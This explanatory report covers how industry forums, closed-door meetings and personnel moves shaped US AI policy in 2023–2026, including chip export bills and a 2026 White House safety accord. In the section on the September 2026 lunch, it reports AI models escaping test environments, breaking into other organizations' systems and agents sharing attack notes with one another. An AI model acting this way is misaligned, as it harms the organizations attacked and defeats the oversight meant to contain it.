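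In May 2024 the Post reported that Helberg and his associates were drafting an executive order to dismantle President Biden's AI rules, for use in a possible Trump presidency. The group also planned to push for more AI grants and contracts. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025, and the Revolving Door Project concludes that Helberg "got exactly what he wanted". But Trump had already promised at a rally in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order. Helberg's group may have supplied a ready proposal once the election made the change possible. Testing this would require comparing the group's draft with the orders Trump signed that January.

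### The July 2025 launch event

On July 23, 2025, the forum and *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four technology investors, held an event in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". One of the podcast's hosts, David Sacks, was also the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Helberg was by then a nominee for a senior State Department post. At the event, Trump presented the White House's AI Action Plan, published that day, and signed three executive orders on faster permits for data centers, exports of American AI systems, and what the administration called "woke" AI in federal agencies.

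*Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) describes an event with an audience of several hundred, patriotic music and videos of giant data centers. The guests included Vice President JD Vance and the chief executives of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Sacks told them that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable," and Vance warned against regulating "ourselves to death". AMD's Lisa Su called the plan an excellent blueprint.

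The plan was finished before the event, so the event can't have shaped it. Trump had commissioned it in January, and Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist on the White House staff, had spent six months producing its 28 pages and more than 90 recommendations. The White House had collected over 10,000 public comments that spring. If people from the forum influenced the plan, they did so during those six months, or earlier, when Trump chose technology investors to write it. By July the government was using the forum to promote its policy to an audience likely to support it.

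The launch may still have affected what happened next, because officials would find it awkward to propose slowing down after their president had presented the plan as a race with China in front of the companies competing in it.

### China in nearly every session, March 2026

The forum met again on March 24, 2026, at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, which had also hosted the launch event. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Shows Off Dimon and Ties to Trump* (2026) names JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon, Palantir's Shyam Sankar and OpenAI's Brad Lightcap as headliners, and notes growing public concern about AI's economic effects and its use in the Iran war. Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark was a headliner in 2025, was absent during a dispute with the Pentagon.

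Munis (2026) reports in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* that China came up in nearly every session, either by name or as an unnamed rival.

| Speaker | Position | What he argued |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson | Republican speaker of the House | Companies should keep chips and data centers in the country and "accept some minor constraints" |
| Rick Scott | Republican senator | China's government "wants to destroy our way of life" |
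| Jim Banks | Republican senator | The race is "a moral fight", and Congress must limit chip exports |
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Defensive measures are right, but the country must also "play offense" |
| Keith Rabois | Managing director, Khosla Ventures, and Helberg's husband | His firm won't invest in China or in anything that helps America's rivals |
| Trae Stephens | Co-founder, Anduril | If Washington and Silicon Valley can't cooperate, China will decide the country's future |

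The speakers agreed that China was the rival but disagreed about what companies should give up to beat it. Munis calls Nvidia the "unnamed culprit" of the day, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been one of the forum's main attractions a year earlier. Nvidia had recently received approval from the US and Chinese governments to sell advanced AI chips in China. The subject was more pressing because, a week before the forum, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the hardware company Supermicro over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

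None of the speakers Munis quotes defended the sales, but the Trump administration had, and it also talked about a race with China. The two sides disagree about what decides the race. If it is computing power, every advanced chip sold to China helps China. If the winner is the country whose technology everyone else builds on, the United States should sell its chips as widely as it can, so that foreign customers don't turn to Chinese ones. Talking about a race with China therefore leaves the export question open, but it means that every answer is judged by national advantage, which leaves less room for questions about wages, privacy or whether to build some systems at all. Sankar treated fears of mass unemployment as an example of a "pathology" in the AI industry.

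Two days later, the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, held its own AI event in a Washington hotel ballroom. Bloomberg Law's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) describes union leaders and a handful of lawmakers planning how to respond as AI threatens to displace workers. They framed American employees as the people at risk, and the companies that had paid for Tuesday's forum as one source of the danger. The unions didn't have to refute what was said about China at that forum, which the House speaker had attended, but they needed legislators to spend time on jobs instead.

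### What happened to the GAIN AI Act

Banks used the March forum to promote his Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. The bill would make companies certify that American customers had a chance to buy advanced AI chips before the companies exported them. It would also require a license for exports to "countries of concern", including China.

The GAIN AI Act was already well known. In September 2025, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2025) publicized an endorsement from Tom Cotton, the third-ranking Senate Republican. By then, Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chairman, had included the text in a set of amendments to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the act. The administration wanted American chips sold in large volumes worldwide, and it worried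 that the act would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. The Senate still passed the act on October 9 as part of its NDAA. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes the package that contained it as a set of noncontroversial amendments.

Supporters argued that chips were scarce and that American startups shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese technology giants. Opponents doubted that there was a shortage and thought the rule would drive friendly countries to other suppliers, according to Mondaq. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the act covered even the older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* lists Microsoft, a major buyer of these chips, as a supporter, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor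 Industry Association as opponents.

The House version of the defense bill had no such provision, and negotiators left it out of the final act in December 2025. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing, and Banks later said the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Kingdon found that interest groups put much of their effort into blocking proposals, and Nvidia's lobbying looks like a successful example. The dispute also makes it harder to claim that "industry" sets the agenda at such forums, since one large technology company fought a bill that another supported.

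Banks's office nevertheless claims partial success, stating in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that a January 2026 Commerce Department rule on the H200, an older Nvidia chip, incorporated GAIN AI's "core principles". On the scale used for NSCAI's recommendations, the rule probably counts as the same aim by other means, because it lets the government approve H200 sales to China case by case and a later administration could change it without Congress.

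On April 30, 2026, Banks introduced a successor to GAIN AI, the AI OVERWATCH Act, with three Democrats and two Republicans as original cosponsors. GAIN AI would have let a company sell chips to China after American customers had the first chance to buy them and the government had granted a license. The new bill would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for a fixed period, regardless of American demand. It retains some of GAIN AI's protection for American supply by requiring the Commerce Department to certify that licensed exports of less advanced chips won't undermine that supply.

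In July his office announced that he had "secured" the act's inclusion in the fiscal 2027 NDAA. But a news report that the office reposted the next day, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), said only that the act and two related bills "may end up" in the Senate bill through a package of amendments. It also said that senators had shortened the proposed ban from two years to 18 months. Democrats had just blocked debate on the whole defense bill, so the Senate hadn't adopted anything. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported that week in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

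The three bills had changed further by December.

| Bill | What it would do, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
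| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching rules |

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to add all three bills to the defense package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on it, so the original GAIN AI Act remains unenacted and its successor is close to passing.

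Kingdon's model fits this history fairly well. The proposal was ready in 2025, when the White House and Nvidia could still stop it, but then the politics changed. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) already described an opening in late November. At a televised hearing on the day Scott gave his approval, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks asked him how he could support the legislation after lobbying so hard against the earlier version. If a window opened that fall, the smuggling and Nvidia's troubles probably did much more to open it than a conference in March.

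### The Reagan National Defense Forum

Two days after that hearing, Banks made his case again at the Reagan National Defense Forum, which the Ronald Reagan Institute hosts at the Reagan presidential library. The forum is older and more military than Hill and Valley. More than 700 people attended the 2026 meeting, according to Kim's *Reagan National Defense Forum* (2026). The Reagan Foundation's *Keynote Address by President Donald J. Trump* (2026) describes Trump as the first sitting president to speak at the forum in its 13 years.

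The two most prominent speeches focused on money. KOGO's *Trump Addresses National Defense At Reagan Library* (2026) reports that the president called for a $1.5 trillion defense budget, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the same figure the next day. EconoTimes' *Hegseth Presses Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget at Reagan Forum* (2026) reports that a former official told Politico Hegseth's speech drew no applause.

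Banks spoke about AI chips and urged the Senate to pass the export controls in the defense bill "now". He called his own bill "SI Overwatch", following Trump's "Super Intelligence" order. He cited a poll that the institute had released for the forum, which he said showed that over 60 percent of Americans "believe we shouldn't send our highest-end chips to China".

IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) gives the actual results. Asked what chip trade policy should prioritize, 64 percent chose preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, and 24 percent chose letting American firms sell abroad. Asked whether the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, 57 percent said yes and 36 percent said no. Banks's description is much closer to the second question, but his figure fits the first, which mentions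 a Chinese military advantage. The seven-point difference doesn't change which side has the majority, but it shows how a forum can supply evidence of public opinion and how the wording of a question can make that evidence slightly stronger.

The institute also produces statistics for people who want to show that something is wrong at the Pentagon. At a separate innovation summit in 2026, it presented a report card that gave defense modernization a "D" for the third year in a row. The Reagan Foundation's *Program and Panel Summaries* describes a panel on the grades that included a venture capitalist, who said investors saw an opportunity in the finding that newer defense technology companies still receive less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract dollars. Whether that share is too low depends on how good the companies' products are, which the percentage doesn't measure. But a bad grade makes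 the status quo look like a problem for which the panelist's industry sells a solution.

Banks also appeared at that summit, with Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego. Both wanted Congress to set a clear legal framework for AI. Banks stressed export controls, while Gallego wanted standards for where the military may use AI in the steps that lead to a strike. Gallego also warned that the best companies would refuse to work with a heavy-handed government. These events can raise policy options other than those their sponsors prefer, and a researcher could trace both senators' proposals through the defense bill.

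### How to tell whether a forum moved the agenda

The March 2026 forum can't have put GAIN AI on the agenda, because the bill had passed the Senate more than five months earlier. Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act 37 days after he spoke at the forum, but Representative Brian Mast had already introduced a House bill with the same name in December 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in January. An earlier forum, Hill and Valley, could have influenced GAIN AI, since it met in April 2025, months before the bill became a serious proposal. Someone could check the recordings for the idea of giving American buyers first refusal.

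The framing of AI as a contest with China is even older. *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus* (Renbarger, 2025) found that anti-China rhetoric dominated the 2025 forum. Bloomberg's account of the 2023 dinner describes lawmakers' rhetoric against Beijing as already intense, and NSCAI had presented AI that way in 2021. A senator who warns about China at a forum would very likely have given the same warning elsewhere, so the speech is almost no evidence that the forum changed the senator's mind.

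Better evidence would come from comparing legislators who attended with similar ones who didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 members who attended averaged two speeches a month mentioning chip exports beforehand and five afterward, while 20 comparable members who stayed away went from 2 to 4.5 over the same period because smuggling cases were in the news. Then 2.5 of the attendees' three additional speeches would probably have happened anyway, leaving an effect of 0.5 speeches a month. Even this estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when the organizers invite people who already care about the subject. Comparing members who had shown equal interest before the invitations went out would help.

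Speeches only measure attention, so a researcher would also want to compare drafts of the bills from before and after the meeting. The reduction of the chip ban from two years to 18 months is a good change to trace. If someone had proposed 18 months at a forum, and no earlier draft, letter or memo contained the figure, the forum would be a plausible source. It would be stronger evidence if a legislator who had ignored chip exports for years attended one dinner and asked staff for a bill the following week.

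Records like these are hard to get. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, and private forums have no duty to publish their guest lists. At the Reagan forum, Banks complained that Huang's public testimony that he hadn't recognized Nvidia's geopolitical importance contradicted "everything that he's ever said" in private meetings at senators' offices. Without a record of those meetings, outsiders can't check Banks's claim.

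## Closed-door meetings that end in a policy document

Some private meetings produce a policy document, which makes them easier to judge than a conversation in a senator's office. But readers can't tell from the document alone how much of it the officials wanted and how much the companies wanted, which depends partly on whether the meeting was a consultation or a bargain.

In April 2026, a House subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to a roundtable. The guests gave recommendations and answered questions, including whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). This was a consultation rather than bargaining, because the lawmakers could decide for themselves what to do with the advice instead of settling terms with the guests.

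Officials can go ahead without the companies' cooperation after a consultation, but a bargain needs the companies' consent. Knowing who wrote the text also helps to tell the two apart. Most cases fall in between, because officials who consult companies usually want their support, and companies that expect a strict law have good reason to accept a mild agreement.

The difference between a consultation and a bargain matters most to people who weren't invited. A union left out of a consultation can still object before the government decides, but after a bargain, officials may tell it that any change would break the deal.

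### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. About half of the 22 guests at the first forum ran or had run technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired NSCAI. Schumer also invited three union leaders, the heads of civil rights groups, a few researchers, and the film studios' chief lobbyist.

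The other eight forums each had a subject, such as jobs, elections, copyright or national security, and the guests varied accordingly. State election officials, for example, came to the forum on elections. More than 150 people took part in the series.

Schumer kept reporters and the public out. More than 60 senators attended the first forum, which he moderated, but they had to submit their questions in writing. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress in private without having to face questions. Senator Josh Hawley, who stayed away, compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

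The organizers replied that people speak more candidly without cameras. That is plausible, since senators at public hearings often use their few minutes to make speeches. But a guest in a closed room can also make a weak argument without an outside expert hearing and correcting it. The organizers reduced this problem somewhat by publishing guests' written statements.

The best-known moment of the first forum became public because Schumer described it to reporters. He had asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. This agreement meant little, because a union leader and a chip executive can both want the government involved but want opposite laws.

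In May 2024 the four senators published their roadmap for AI policy. Its eight policy sections match the subjects of the eight later forums, so the meetings clearly shaped its structure. The senators endorsed a $32 billion research target and asked committees to consider legislation on dozens of topics, but included no bill text. A coalition of advocacy groups, including the AI Now Institute, responded with a "shadow report" in which they accused the senators of serving the industry and offering the public little protection.

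The forums were a consultation, even if the guest list favored companies. The senators wrote the roadmap themselves and could have published the same one if Zuckerberg had walked out. There are no public transcripts to compare with the roadmap, so it is much harder to tell which guests persuaded them.

### The Homeland Security board

The Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, along with an airline executive, a governor, a mayor and several civil rights leaders. That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, that divided voluntary responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society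 and government.

This was closer to bargaining than the Insight Forums were, because companies helped write duties they could later decline to perform. The board ended before it was clear whether companies would perform them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had called for the board, and the department dismissed its advisory committee members.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

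The Biden White House had bargained with AI companies more directly a year before the board. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eleven weeks of further talks led to voluntary commitments, which those four companies announced in July with Amazon, Meta and Inflection. Eight more companies joined in September.

The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect the files that contain their trained models, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available. The companies meant the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

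In October 2023, Biden made part of the bargain legally binding by ordering developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. He used a statute that gives presidents powers over industrial production. The requirement lasted until Trump revoked the order.

The companies kept their other promises unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed, since outsiders had no other way to check. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model files. The scores probably understate what some companies did, because a company may do more than it discloses, especially about security.

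### An order called off, and a framework kept private

In 2026, the second Trump administration's dealings with AI companies moved further toward bargaining. In May the White House was preparing an executive order to create some oversight of powerful new models. Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, previously Trump's AI adviser, persuaded it to put the order on hold, according to sources cited in *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, from the news site Semafor. They found allies among officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. OpenAI, however, supported the order.

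Sacks reportedly said at first that he wouldn't oppose voluntary testing. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cites a Politico report that he later warned Trump the testing could work like a licensing system and slow the release of new models. He also feared that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

This episode doesn't fit either definition well. As in a consultation, the White House had written its own text and could issue it without the companies' signatures. But a few executives had something close to a veto, at least for a while. Trump did order officials to create a voluntary review system in June. To learn what the executives gained from the delay, one would have to compare the May draft with the order he signed.

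OpenAI also published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Because the blueprint was public, critics could respond to each provision, as Khan does, but they had no such chance with the system the administration was developing.

On August 4 the White House reviewed its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to it. Forlini (2026) reported that day in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish the details. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that developers may give the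 government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose files the developer keeps private, if they are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. One person familiar with the meeting told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition.

Models that anyone can download appear to be outside the system. Their developers could benefit from less review, or lose customers who prefer a model the government has reviewed. A small company can't plan for either result without seeing the rules, and only a handful of companies attended the meeting.

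Two critics who usually disagree about AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Schumer's argument about candor doesn't apply to their objection, because it is a reason to keep a discussion private and the administration was withholding the result. Some secrecy about the tests may be justified, because a published list of dangerous tasks could help people misuse a model, but that wouldn't explain hiding which companies and models the system covers.

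The August system falls between consultation and bargaining. Officials spent two months developing it, but they couldn't make it work without the companies' consent.

### The lunch on September 29, 2026

By late September, the companies' own disclosures had increased the pressure for rules. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. In OpenAI's case, AI agents had left notes for one another and shared partial attack methods before a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also dropped a planned release over safety concerns.

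*The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties were losing patience with AI companies. The companies seemed to welcome regulation in general but were often unhelpful about the details. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said OpenAI had been "playing games" after it backed out of testifying at a hearing. OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that the company had engaged constructively in dozens of meetings. One senior Democratic aide called OpenAI very accessible but complained that the whole industry was slow and indecisive about regulation.

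The administration didn't want strict rules. The day before the lunch, Gold (2026) wrote in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the visiting executives were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". House Speaker Mike Johnson thought some oversight and transparency would help, but he didn't commit to passing a bill that year.

For *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained a list of 31 people who had accepted invitations. They name 29 guests besides Trump and Johnson, so the total apparently includes those two.

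| Role | Expected guests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 6 |
| Chip makers | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sanjay Mehrotra (Micron), Lisa Su (AMD), Hock Tan (Broadcom) | 4 |
| Investors | Brad Gerstner (Altimeter), Chamath Palihapitiya (Social Capital), David Sacks (Craft Ventures) | 3 |
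| Defense contractors | Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Brandon Daniels (Exiger) | 3 |
| Other technology companies | Nikesh Arora (Palo Alto Networks), Jeff Bezos (Amazon), Bill McDermott (ServiceNow) | 3 |
| Officials | Trump, Vice President JD Vance, Johnson and nine others, including the treasury and commerce secretaries, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence | 12 |

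Some of these labels are debatable. Microsoft and Google also sell to the Pentagon, and Sacks was an investor who advised Trump on AI.

Nobody on the list represented a union, a civil rights group, a university or an independent safety organization. Johnson was the only member of Congress on it, so no Democrat and no senator was due to attend. Altman was in San Francisco for OpenAI's developer conference and sent Brockman, the company's president. Schumer's first forum had also favored executives, but it included several people likely to disagree with them.

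### What the companies signed

The meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of controls.

An incident like the ones that summer shows how the layers should work together. Suppose a company is testing an AI agent that isn't supposed to reach the internet, and the agent finds a way to reach it.

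The first layer is the company's internal controls, which monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and whether models "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the example, monitoring software should detect the agent's first outside connection.

The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. If engineers had switched off the monitoring to speed up the test, this team should find out.

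For the third layer, the company brings in an external auditor or evaluator to check the controls, in case the internal team is careless or under pressure. The fourth is an independent board committee, which receives reports from the auditors and from the people running the controls. The committee must also make sure problems are fixed, even if that delays a product the chief executive wants to release.

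The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, Mascellino reports. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The four layers don't provide for that, since each company monitors itself and hires its own auditor. Rivals could question one another's practices at the meetings, but they would know only what each company chose to tell them.

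The accord has no legal force of its own, though Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that ignored it could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that mislead consumers about their practices. The commission would need evidence that the company had broken a sufficiently clear public promise.

Trump signed one binding document that day, the executive order on the term "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order was separate from the accord. It requires federal agencies to change their vocabulary, but the accord is not binding, so the companies can drop their safety controls.

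### Who wrote the accord

Zuckerberg apparently had the largest part in writing the pact. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that he began thinking about it at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text. The claim about his role seems to rest on unnamed sources, and someone close to Meta might want him to get the credit. Earlier drafts or emails would show how much other companies and White House staff changed.

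If the reports are right, the accord is the clearest case of bargaining here, and it is unusual because a company wrote the first offer. Zuckerberg had helped persuade the White House in May to put its own oversight order on hold, and four months later he was writing the text that the president signed.

The signing came at most nine days after the state dinner. Six competing companies could hardly have agreed so quickly to major changes in their business, and they had little time to ask outside experts whether the controls were adequate.

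Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, although both had signed the 2023 commitments. They may have disliked the terms or had too little time to review them, or the organizers may have wanted a shorter list of signatories.

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, 15 by September 2023 | Six |
| Main author | White House and companies, over several weeks | Reportedly Zuckerberg, in days |
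| Outside check | Outsiders test models before release | Outsiders check whether the company's controls work |
| Who gets the information | The public, governments and other companies | A committee of the company's board |
| Other subjects | Marking AI-generated content, protecting model files, research on bias and privacy | None among the four layers |
| Link to law | Lasts until similar regulations take effect | Accepts that laws or regulations may eventually make sense |

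The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments in that it covers training and gives particular people inside the company the job of fixing problems. Testing a model before release doesn't help much if the model breaks into other systems during training, as happened in 2026. The accord is weaker on openness, because none of its four layers involves a report to the government or the public.

### What has happened since

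OpenAI has described some changes that resemble the first layer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

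The accord probably didn't cause these changes. OpenAI began the pause nine days before the signing, and the security failures were reason enough to make them. The changes also don't include the accord's third layer, an external audit.

It will be difficult to check whether the other signatories have kept their promises. A company could hire an auditor, receive a critical report and disclose none of this without breaking the accord. Useful evidence would include the names of the auditors and board committee members, and at least a summary of the findings.

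### Concession or substitute for law

Amodei and Sacks interpreted the accord differently. Amodei, who has called for slower development, told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and seemed to suggest that little else was needed.

The accord would be a concession by industry if it made companies do something burdensome that they weren't already doing, and if outsiders could tell whether they had done it. By that standard the first layer is a small concession, because most of the signatories had already published policies for monitoring dangerous abilities. The fourth layer isn't new for everyone either, as OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. An independent committee might matter more at Meta, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and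 can replace directors who resist him.

The external audit is probably the largest concession, but its scope is narrow. The auditor assesses whether controls work as intended, not whether they are good enough. If a company intends to review 1 percent of its agents' actions, an auditor could confirm that it does and give it a clean report.

The accord would be a substitute for law if it made legislation less likely, but it could also be a real concession. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a law that would cost it $100 million a year, for an expected cost of $30 million. Signing an accord would cost it $15 million a year but lower the chance of the law to 10 percent. Its expected cost would then be $15 million plus $10 million, or $25 million, so signing would save it $5 million a year. Economists who study voluntary environmental agreements, such as Kathleen Segerson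 and Thomas Miceli, find that what companies will agree to depends heavily on how credible the threat of legislation is.

The White House posed little threat of regulation to the AI companies in September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Basu concludes that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the summer's failures. This is decent evidence that the administration was using the accord in place of rules, but weaker evidence that the accord prevented any, because Trump had opposed new safety rules before Zuckerberg drafted it.

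The wording fits Amodei's view better than Sacks's. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, which would be odd to include if the only aim was to prevent legislation. But the clause sets no date or condition for a law, so a company could quote it for years while opposing every bill.

Sacks's own warning in May is another reason to doubt that the accord will only block legislation. He worried that a later government could easily make a voluntary procedure mandatory, and Biden had done roughly that with part of the 2023 commitments. If six companies hire auditors and set up board committees, Congress could more easily require the same of everyone, and the signatories would find it awkward to call the requirements unworkable.

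Congress may soon be more interested in trying. Khanna told Axios before the lunch that he would "get" OpenAI once he chaired his committee, and Democrats swept the midterm elections in November. He has proposed a law that would require a "kill switch" for AI systems that escape control, which goes well beyond the accord. A bill that only made the four layers mandatory and required companies to publish the audits would be a better test of the signatories' intentions, since they could no longer object to the controls themselves.

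## The revolving door between companies, commissions and government

David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, was invited to the September 2026 lunch as an investor, but he also had a part-time government role. In August the Revolving Door Project listed him as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. People with careers like his can take a company's ideas into government, or the government's plans back to a company, without an organized gathering.

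The revolving door is the movement of people, in both directions, between government posts and the companies or groups that those posts affect. Examples include a general who retires and joins a missile maker, and a software executive who takes charge of federal software policy. A chemist who leaves a paint company to work on farm subsidies doesn't count, because the new post barely affects the old employer.

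### Arrangements that resemble it

In the simplest case of the revolving door, a person leaves one employer for another. People also use the term for several arrangements that let someone work for the government while keeping an outside job or salary.

| Arrangement | Who pays the salary | Limits on later work |
|---|---|---|
| Change of job (the revolving door itself) | Each employer in turn | A permanent ban on representing others to the government about a contract or case the official handled; senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year or more |
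| Fellowship paid by an outside funder | A nonprofit | In the Senate, full-time fellows who stay over 90 days accept the staff ethics code, which bars a new lobbyist from lobbying the old office for a year |
| Temporary loan of staff | The home institution, the agency, or both | The same permanent ban as for other federal employees |
| Special government employee | The agency, or nobody | The same permanent ban; the one-year ban covers only senior advisers who worked at least 60 days in their last year |
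| Reserve military commission | The military for days on duty, the civilian employer otherwise | On short training duty, the same as for a special government employee |

Agencies borrow many of their outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The staff can come from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The act doesn't cover companies, but the Pentagon has a separate exchange program in which a company keeps paying the employee it lends. Agencies can also appoint special government employees, whom they expect to work no more than 130 days in a year. Elon Musk had this status at the White House in 2025.

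Most limits on what officials can do after leaving government restrict their contact with it but still let them take the new job. Suppose a Pentagon official spends two years on a contract for AI software and then joins a rival of the company that won it. She is permanently barred from lobbying the department about that contract, but she can tell her new colleagues how officials there think about AI and suggest whom to call. Congress has been stricter with generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank, who are barred from lobbying the department on defense matters for up to two years, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Defense Industry’s Revolving Door*.

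Longer bans would close some of these gaps, but they might deter people who expect to need a job afterward. Those who still applied could be richer or more partisan, and officials might stay in office longer to postpone the ban.

An official who changes jobs may favor a past or future employer. Part-time arrangements carry a more immediate risk because the adviser works for the government and an outside employer at the same time.

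### Where the people went

The table follows eight people connected with the commissions, forums and companies described so far.

| Person | Post | Dates | Next or additional post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | NSCAI commissioner | From 2018 | White House technology and national security staff |
| Jason Matheny | White House | March 2021 to June 2022 | President of RAND, from July 2022 |
| Ylli Bajraktari | Executive director, NSCAI | Until October 2021 | President of SCSP |
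| Michael Kratsios | Chief of staff, Thiel Capital | 2014 to 2017 | White House deputy chief technology officer |
| Michael Kratsios | US chief technology officer; also acting Pentagon research chief from 2020 | 2019 to 2021 | Managing director, Scale AI |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI | From 2021 | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, from 2025 |
| Jacob Helberg | Senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive | 2023 to 2025 | White House economic adviser, then under secretary of state from October 2025 |
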